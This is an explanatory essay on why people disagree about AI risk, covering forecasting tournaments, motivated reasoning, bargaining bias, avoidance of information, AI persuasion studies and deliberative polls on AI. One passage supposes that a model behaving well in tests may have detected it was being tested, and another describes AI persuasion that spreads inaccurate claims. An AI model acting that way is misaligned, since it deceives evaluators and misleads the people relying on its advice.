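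Resolving a single question can still close a large gap between people's forecasts if they disagree only about the answer to that question. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but one thinks that growth is far more likely than the other does. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will almost agree about the risk.

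The real participants were more like Anna and Ben, because they disagreed about what events would mean. When the researchers asked how world economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would affect the risk, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

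The groups also disagreed about whom to trust. One proposed crux was whether, by 2030, at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers thought so differently that a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, learning the answer would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%, because both thought the researchers would probably stay worried, which would make the concerned participant more worried too.

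### Agreement about the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a longer period and a broader range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being, all caused by AI. The groups' median estimates were much closer over the whole period than before 2100:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
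| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.) Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically important areas. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

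The two groups therefore disagreed less than it appears from the headline numbers, although neither had persuaded the other. The institute found this agreement by asking a different question. The agreement is also little help in making decisions about AI now, since someone who expects the trouble to come after 2200 has little reason to delay a model this year. Some sceptics still favoured caution. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

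Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The subtitle changed from referring to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to referring to its "limits".

### Have events done more than argument?

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about standard tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%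 and the experts 24.6%.

A neutral observer should therefore trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. It's less clear that they deserve more trust on the danger, because a person can accept that AI is improving quickly and still expect people to control it. The tournament's data don't settle this question. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects like climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The participants who forecast best were no more or less worried about the long run than those who forecast worst. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

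The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel that answers new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. As groups, experts and superforecasters were already fairly close. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between them, and where they did differ, the experts expected faster progress.

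The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the two groups moved closer together on how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. On one measure, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

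This is weak evidence that events can bring people together where argument has failed. The panel question was about the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so a superforecaster might raise their estimate of AI's importance by a whole level without becoming more afraid of it. The gap was also small to begin with. Over the same nine months, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, and the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

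### Why the participants stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on both studies, gave a similar account in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Sceptics tend to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. The groups also disagree about how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

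One of the concerned participants pointed out that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items with even odds, the sceptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 97%. Each side can accept the other's arithmetic and still think the other started from the wrong list.

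Some readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* doubted that these were differences in worldview. The concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with many steps, but one reader pointed out that nobody had checked whether they reasoned this way on other subjects. If they did it only about AI, it might be special pleading for an idea they were attached to. Another reader thought that anyone predicting a break with history would have to argue this way, because the historical record favours the other side. Both objections are fair, and the study can't resolve them because it covered only one topic.

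Misunderstanding seems a less likely explanation, because in a survey at the end, each group could mostly reproduce the other's best arguments. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may therefore have understood the individual arguments better than the starting point behind them.

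There is little sign that more time would have helped. The sceptics spent about two weeks' worth of full-time work on the project, and their median moved by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group spent much less, so the study is a weaker test of whether sceptics could persuade them. People in other fields also change their minds slowly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done research with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory.

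A more serious possibility is that the questions were poor. The researchers never asked how participants would respond if several surprising things happened together, which might be what it takes to change someone's mind. Quick answers were also unreliable. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of a catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than their starting forecast. A crux that seems to close 5% of a gap might therefore close much more of it, or none.

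The sample was also small and unusual. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and it drew the sceptics from those who still thought the risk was low after a tournament designed to let people persuade each other. Such people are probably harder to persuade than an ordinary minister or company director who has thought little about the subject. Still, the tournament was nearly eight times as large and didn't select for disagreement in this way, and its participants' views moved just as little.

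The best-supported explanation is that participants interpreted the same evidence differently, for whatever reason. If so, better forecasts and clearer arguments will reduce disagreement less than tests whose meaning both sides have accepted in advance. The METR question came closest to such a test. The median sceptic thought a positive finding only 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of the danger tenfold, to 1%, if there were one. Most sceptics who had found theoretical arguments unconvincing said they would take a real demonstration seriously.

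The participants also had little to gain or lose from the answer. The institute paid them by the hour, and sceptics who became more worried did not have to cancel any products. Some of the concerned group had built careers around AI risk, which may have given them a reason to keep their views, but nobody was negotiating over money or power. They still disagreed after months of discussion, more because of their beliefs than their interests. The head of an AI company would find the evidence just as hard to interpret, and would also have billions of dollars that depended on which interpretation was right.

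## What do people do with information that goes against their side or their interests?

The forecasters who continued to disagree about AI risk had little to gain from either answer, but most people who make decisions about AI have something to gain or belong to a group that expects them to hold a certain view. In experiments, people in that position sometimes misread unwelcome evidence, weigh it in their own favour or avoid looking at it.

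### Loyalty to a group

In spring 2013 Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are better at accepting evidence that their political side would dislike. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, describe how they gave 1,111 American adults a small table and asked what it showed. One version reported an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

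| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use it** | 107 | 21 |

The trial suggests that the cream does harm, because only 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream can seem to work because 223 users got better and only 75 didn't, and because only 107 people got better without it. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream effective. Others saw the numbers in a table about gun control, which showed how many cities had a rise or a fall in crime among those that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and those that hadn't.

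Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. On the skin cream question, people with higher numeracy (skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully) did better, and politics made no difference. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy got that question right, compared with 57% on the gun control question. People were more likely to find the correct answer on gun control when it matched their politics, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

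Skill with numbers seems to have widened the divide between liberals and conservatives because people used it selectively. A quick reading of each table gave the wrong answer. Numerate people looked again and found the mistake when they disliked that answer, but mostly stopped there when they liked it. Numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to notice that a ban had increased crime, but only 3 points more likely to notice that a ban had reduced it. For liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the ban had reduced crime and 11 when it hadn't.

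Kahan and colleagues argue that this behaviour can be rational. One voter's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on policy, but a voter who disagrees with their group can lose friends, trust and sometimes work. Each person therefore has a reason to believe what their group believes, even though everyone suffers if the country gets the facts wrong. More education wouldn't remove this incentive. In an earlier study, Kahan and other colleagues found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill were more divided over the risks of climate change. That study was a survey, so it can't show that knowledge caused the division. People who care most about politics may also learn more science.

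The argument fits an ordinary voter better than the head of an AI company, who may suffer from a mistake and whose beliefs affect what happens. But the head of a company can also lose investors, colleagues and status by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, possibly long before any disaster. Kahan and colleagues also stress that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work. People with more scientific understanding generally make better use of evidence on such questions, so it matters a lot whether opinions about AI risk become a sign of which side someone is on.

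### Do opposed groups move apart?

Later studies have cast doubt on the claim that numerical skill makes partisan bias worse. The original estimate was imprecise, with a 20-point difference between the more and less numerate and a margin of error of 16 points. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues described a similar experiment about immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. They again found that people were less likely to use their numerical skill when the evidence went against their politics, but saw no sign that the most numerate were more polarised. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample drawn to represent the American population.

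Researchers have also argued about what counts as a replication. After the psychologists Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to find the effect, Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), published a guest post asking whether the pair's study was a convincing test of it. The Stagnaro result is harder to set aside because its sample was large and representative. It is now safer to assume that analytical power does little to protect people from partisan bias than that it makes the bias worse.

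Some of this apparent bias may come from people's prior beliefs rather than loyalty to their side. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook pointed out in 2020 that people with different politics usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and that anyone should be more suspicious of a result that conflicts with what they already have reason to believe. A liberal who has read several studies in which gun bans reduced crime might look harder for a mistake in a table that shows the opposite, even if they don't care about loyalty. Prior beliefs can't fully excuse a wrong answer in Kahan's experiment, because people only had to say what the table showed, but they could explain why people checked some tables more carefully than others.

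In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting people strengthened their mistaken beliefs. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more confident that it had them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, including when the facts embarrassed their own side.

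The political scientist Alexander Coppock found the same pattern for political arguments more broadly. *Persuasion in Parallel* draws on many randomised experiments in which supporters and opponents of a policy saw the same information. Both groups' views usually moved towards the position the information supported, by similar small amounts. In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and said it made their views more extreme. When Coppock repeated the experiment, the two groups didn't move apart. He argues that people can dislike a message and think poorly of its evidence but still find it somewhat persuasive.

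When information shifts opposing groups equally in the same direction, they remain as divided as before. Suppose that 70% of one party and 30% of another support a law requiring outside tests of AI models. A convincing report raises support by five points in each party, to 75% and 35%. The gap is still 40 points, but if the parties are the same size, overall support has risen from 50% to 55%, which could be enough to pass the law. Information can therefore improve a collective decision without bringing the groups closer together, provided that overall support is already near the level at which the decision changes.

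With enough evidence, the gap would close too. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and another thinks there is an 80% chance. Both see a test result that is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. They move to 18% and 89%, so they are about as far apart as before. After ten independent results of this kind, both would be above 99%. But someone has to produce the ten results, and both people have to agree on what each one means. Neither condition is easy to meet for AI risk.

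### Judging one's own case

Most of the people in these studies had no money at stake. In the early 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues began a series of experiments on people who did. They paired students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. They then guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small reward for a close guess, and tried to agree on a settlement. If they couldn't agree within half an hour, the judge's figure of $30,560 applied. Both sides also paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a deal.

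In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much less likely to settle. This alone didn't prove that biased guesses prevented deals, since a stubborn person might both guess optimistically and refuse to compromise.

*Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes a version of the experiment, published in 1995, that dealt with this problem by changing when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew their role before they read the file. The rest learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant only after they had read the file, judged what a fair settlement would be and guessed the award. About 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Everyone had the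 same information and the same costs of delay when they negotiated, but the students who knew their roles from the start had read the evidence with their side in mind.

A difference in expectations can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose that going to court would cost each side $5,000. A plaintiff who expects to win $40,000 will accept no less than $35,000, while a defendant who expects to lose $20,000 will pay no more than $25,000. So they go to court and spend $10,000 between them that a settlement would have saved. If both had expected $30,000, any settlement between $25,000 and $35,000 would have left both better off.

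The same thing could happen to two states negotiating over AI. In the earlier example, each expected 5 whether they split 10 evenly or raced at even odds for shares of 9 and 1. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 from racing, and both will probably refuse to split. They can't both be right, because their expectations add up to 13.2 and there is only 10 to share. Drexler's hope that uncertainty will make rivals cooperate depends on their admitting they don't know who would win.

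The size of the effect is in doubt. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they learned their roles first, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical test favoured there being no effect. They still considered the replication a success, partly because they could explain the drop in settlements. Participants who knew their role gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, and this accounted for the whole drop.

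The stakes were low in the laboratory, where $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth one real dollar, and students may behave differently from professionals. But Spamann (2024) cites research showing that practising lawyers are too optimistic about their own side's cases, though lawyers also partly choose which side to work for. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that suited its argument, and strikes were more likely where the two sides' comparisons differed more. In a lecture, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the economist David Autor notes that the negotiators may have been choosing comparisons strategically without believing them, and that something else could have caused the strikes.

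The bias can be reduced. Babcock and colleagues told half of another group of students that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write down those weaknesses before negotiating. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs without the instruction. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of under $5,000, compared with about $22,000 without the instruction. There were only 49 pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the two groups was large.

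In an earlier experiment, warning students about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were not biased themselves. A leader who has read a lot about motivated reasoning may therefore be no less prone to it, and quicker to suspect it in a rival.

### When sharing information makes a dispute worse

Courts often require each side in a lawsuit to show the other its evidence before trial. Most theories of this process assume that it brings the two sides' expectations closer and makes settlement easier. Loewenstein and Moore (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, tested this in another bargaining experiment. Sharing information brought expectations closer and led to faster settlement when the information had one obvious interpretation, but it pushed expectations further apart and delayed settlement when the information was open to several.

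This seems to conflict with Coppock's results, but Coppock's participants mostly read material that pointed clearly in one direction. Ambiguous material gives each side something to use, and a person about to negotiate has a reason to look for it. Anna and Ben disagreed about a company's safety report even though neither had a stake in the answer. If Anna worked for the company and Ben for its rival, each would also have a motive to read it the way they did.

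Much of the information about AI risk is ambiguous. If a model behaves well in tests, it may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested. A laboratory that wants to release the model can adopt the first explanation, and a rival that wants to delay it can adopt the second. A longer report may give both of them more evidence to cite. It would be harder for them to pick the explanation that suits them if they agreed, before the test, which results would lead to a delay.

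### Leaving the facts unread

People may also avoid information rather than misinterpret it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, a 2007 paper by Dana, Weber and Kuang, studied whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. In the simplest version of the experiment, one person chose between two payments for themselves and a stranger. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. About 74% of choosers gave up a dollar and took option B.

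In another version, choosers could see that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, but not what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's payments were the same as in the simple version or swapped. If they were swapped, A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1, so A was better for both people. Choosers could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. About 44% didn't click. When the payments were the same as in the simple version, only about 38% of choosers took the fair option.

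Staying ignorant gave people an excuse to take the extra dollar. If they didn't click, each option gave the stranger $3 on average, so their choice didn't seem to hurt anyone. Many people who would have been fair if they had known the facts were apparently willing to be selfish when they could avoid finding out. Kuang and colleagues conclude that some of the generosity in such experiments comes from wanting to avoid looking or feeling selfish, rather than from concern for the other person.

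The experiment was small, but the result has held up. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), Larson and Capra confirmed it with a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined results from similar studies with more than 6,000 participants. About 40% avoided learning how their choices would affect someone else. People acted generously about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid this information than when they received it automatically. Some of those who didn't look may have been inattentive or uninterested. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to look than when they could stay ignorant by doing nothing.

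Under Good's theorem, free information never leaves a decider worse off, but the theorem counts only the payoffs from the final choice, so it doesn't show that this behaviour is irrational. Pressing the button was free, but a chooser who pressed it could then have to either give up a dollar or feel guilty. A company has further reasons not to look. If it runs a test, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a court may treat it more harshly than if it had never run the test, and employees who see the result may object or resign. A company might therefore skip even a test that cost nothing and took no time.

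An organisation can make it easier to stay ignorant. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. Someone whose colleagues also haven't asked about a danger will rarely hear anything that forces them to consider it.

So even a free and accurate forecasting tool won't inform a decision-maker who prefers not to ask it for advice. Grossman's result suggests that the way people receive information matters as much as its price. A rule that sends every test result to the board and an outside regulator would make it harder for them to remain ignorant than a rule that lets them request the results.

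### Can an AI adviser change this?

The students in the lawsuit experiments read fixed documents. An AI adviser can ask what someone believes and why, and then reply to those reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, their belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and it was still about that much lower two months later.

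This is better than parallel movement, because the conversations brought the people who were wrong closer to everyone else. The participants also seem to have become better informed. A professional fact-checker judged that over 99% of a sample of the model's claims were true. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, the conversation didn't reduce their belief in it.

But AI can persuade people without informing them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can persuade people to give up some of their own money, but not that the donors understood the cause better. A donation is also a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a product.

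In an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and a different group of colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A listener who is convinced by an argument full of facts may therefore end up with more false beliefs.

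One way to tell information from persuasion is to ask what the adviser would have argued if the facts had been different. Suppose an AI adviser always argues for releasing a model, whatever the safety tests found. It might persuade every member of a board, but its advice contains no information about whether the model is safe. In Blackwell's terms, the adviser has added so much noise to the test results that nothing is left of them. A board member who knew this would ignore the advice, but one who didn't might become more confident in voting for release without having any better reason to.

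Secret persuasion over a long period seems to be less powerful than many people feared. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about hidden manipulation, at least on one policy, but it also suggests that an adviser who only mentions unwelcome points in passing will change few minds.

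None of these experiments tested an AI adviser with someone who stood to lose a great deal by accepting its advice. An adviser could well help such a person, for instance by listing the weaknesses in their case, as Babcock's students did for themselves, but the students did so because the experimenters told them to. A chief executive who wants to release a model can ask an AI for the best arguments against release, or for the best arguments in favour and take those to the board.

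## What do members of the public decide when they are informed about AI and deliberate?

For several decades, political scientists have designed meetings where everyone hears arguments from more than one side and discusses them with people who disagree. This makes it harder for one person to control which arguments the group hears, as a chief executive can with a board. Some of these meetings have been about AI. The members of the public who take part have no product to release, so their conclusions give some idea of what informed people would choose if they didn't stand to profit from the choice.

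### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it. Most people have little reason to consider an issue carefully on their own, since each has only one vote among millions. In a meeting of a few hundred people, each opinion counts for more.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A research organisation had picked them at random, using a method that made the group resemble the electorate. Before they saw any materials, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing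 views, that gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained to hide their own opinions, and agreed on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end, everyone filled in the questionnaire again in private. A control group of 844 people who stayed at home also answered it twice, so the researchers could separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news.

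A citizens' assembly also starts with random selection, briefings and small groups, but it usually meets over several weekends and has to agree on recommendations. In 2004, British Columbia's assembly of about 160 members recommended a new voting system, which then won about 58% of the vote in a referendum that required 60%. Participants in a deliberative poll don't make a group decision, so they feel less pressure to go along with the majority, but they also don't have to work out a compromise.

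### Do people who deliberate move closer together?

Many Democrats and Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale on 26 of the 47 proposals in Dallas. The average gap between the parties' ratings on those 26 fell from about 3.9 points to about 3.0. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees dropped from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond dropped from 62% to 21%. Each party's feelings towards the other warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale, while the control group barely changed.

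About three-quarters of the disagreement remained on Sunday afternoon. The gap grew slightly on a few proposals, including the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in renewable energy. Where the gap narrowed, it was often mainly because one party moved, with Republicans shifting on immigration and Democrats on expensive economic programmes. The briefings may have favoured one side on a particular topic, but a general slant to the left or right would not explain why people moved in both directions.

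The change may not last either. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues also found that some effects faded, but more than a year later the weekend still seemed to affect how people intended to vote.

They observe that in earlier deliberative polls that tested parts of the process separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Coppock's participants did change their minds after only reading, but by small amounts. A tool that gives everyone an excellent briefing may therefore achieve much less than the same briefing followed by a weekend of discussion.

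But discussion can push people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a 2005 experiment in which 63 people from two Colorado cities discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked to each other, as did people from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions became more alike within each group and further apart between the two cities.

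Sunstein gives two reasons for this kind of polarisation. Members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for one side, so they mostly hear those arguments from each other. They also compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their views to fit in. The exchange of arguments can polarise a group even if nobody is biased. If the model in the earlier example had passed both Anna's test and Ben's, each would have started out 75% confident that it was safe, and both would have been right to move to 90% after sharing their results, because the tests were independent. But if neighbours all repeat an argument from the same newspaper, they have only one piece of evidence and would be wrong to count it several times.

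The Dallas design addressed both problems. It mixed people at random, so most groups included members of both parties, and the briefings and moderators supplied arguments that participants hadn't raised. Participants also didn't have to reveal their final opinions. Because the two experiments differed in all these ways, we can't tell from comparing them how much each feature contributed. An AI company team discussing whether to release a model is probably more like the Boulder groups, since its members share an employer and have heard many of the same arguments.

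### Agreeing on what the options involve

Deliberation can help a group decide even when its members still want different things. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens rank three options for a new AI model:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimists** | Release now | Test first | Never release |
| **Moderates** | Test first | Never release | Release now |
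| **Opponents** | Never release | Release now | Test first |

Two-thirds of these people prefer releasing now to testing first, two-thirds prefer testing first to never releasing, and two-thirds prefer never releasing to releasing now. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. If they vote on two options at a time, the person who sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

The opponents cause the cycle by ranking testing last. Perhaps they think outside tests are a sham that would make a dangerous model look safe. Discussion might convince them that testing is a real compromise between releasing the model and shelving it, so that they move it up to second place. Testing would then beat each of the other options by two to one, although the three groups would still have different first choices. Political scientists call these rankings "single-peaked", meaning that everyone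 agrees on how to arrange the options along a line, here from least to most cautious, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

List, Luskin and colleagues, in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, found that people's rankings did come closer to this pattern in real deliberative polls. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about which option was best did not fully explain it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) qualifies the theory behind this result. In its computer simulations, rational deliberation tended to bring rankings closer to a looser pattern, in which people can have several equally good favourites. The paper argues that agreement about what is at stake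 doesn't explain this looser pattern.

A group can also agree on a mistaken view of its options. If outside tests are worthless, the opponents understood the choice better before the discussion than after it. The compromise also wins only because everyone accepts the vote. Two rival laboratories could agree that testing lies between releasing and shelving and still have no vote that binds them both.

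### AI as a mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study of a system that helps groups find a statement they can all support. They named it the "Habermas Machine" after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about democratic discussion. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then chose one through a simulated election. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

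The more than 5,000 participants in Britain preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. However, the researchers had built the system to find wording that people would endorse, and it didn't check whether their opinions were based on facts. If all the members of a group believed the same falsehood about a technology, they could strongly endorse a statement that repeated it.

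A year earlier, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement from large online discussions into rules for AI assistants. Experts and the public revised the rules before a final vote. In three trials with Americans, on medical advice, vaccines and wars, 75% to 81% of people supported the final rules. Each trial took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, so a government or company could easily afford to repeat the process. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to oversee deliberation that relies on AI.

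### What people decided about AI

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several deliberative polls on AI, often with Meta. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). A year later, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, and wanted it to tell them what it was doing.

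Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held two more forums in November 2025. One, which involved six companies, asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final step.

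In the other forum, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI that can record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives detailed figures:

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported recording only when the wearer directs it | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Opposed letting the glasses decide when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Supported letting workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
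| Supported having no rules on use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Supported letting governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% |

Much of the change came from people who had been undecided. The share who wanted the glasses to decide when to record hardly changed, from 18% to 16%, but the share in the middle or with no opinion fell from 27% to 11%. The average rating for letting governments decide didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. The lab had a control group, but the published report compares the two groups only at the start, so events outside the forum could have caused some of the changes.

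Participants learned more about terms than about how the technology works. The share who could pick out an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. People can decide whether they want strangers filming them without knowing much about training data, but they would need a lot more technical knowledge to judge whether a laboratory's safety plan is adequate, which experienced researchers also find difficult.

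Participants did not all converge. Before the event, people with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal, but afterwards they differed on seven. Urban, suburban and rural participants, however, went from differing on ten proposals to differing on two.

A computer program moderated these discussions over video. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and stepped in when someone was rude. More than 90% of participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% thought that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In Dallas, more than 90% had strongly disagreed with a similar statement about their human moderators.

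Canada has held youth forums on AI, and *GenZAI Online Participation Report* describes an online platform, launched in December 2025, where any Canadian could respond to the first forum's recommendations. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a series called Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* draws on the sixth round, which covered AI agents. These dialogues reach people in many countries but are closer to surveys than to a global citizens' assembly.

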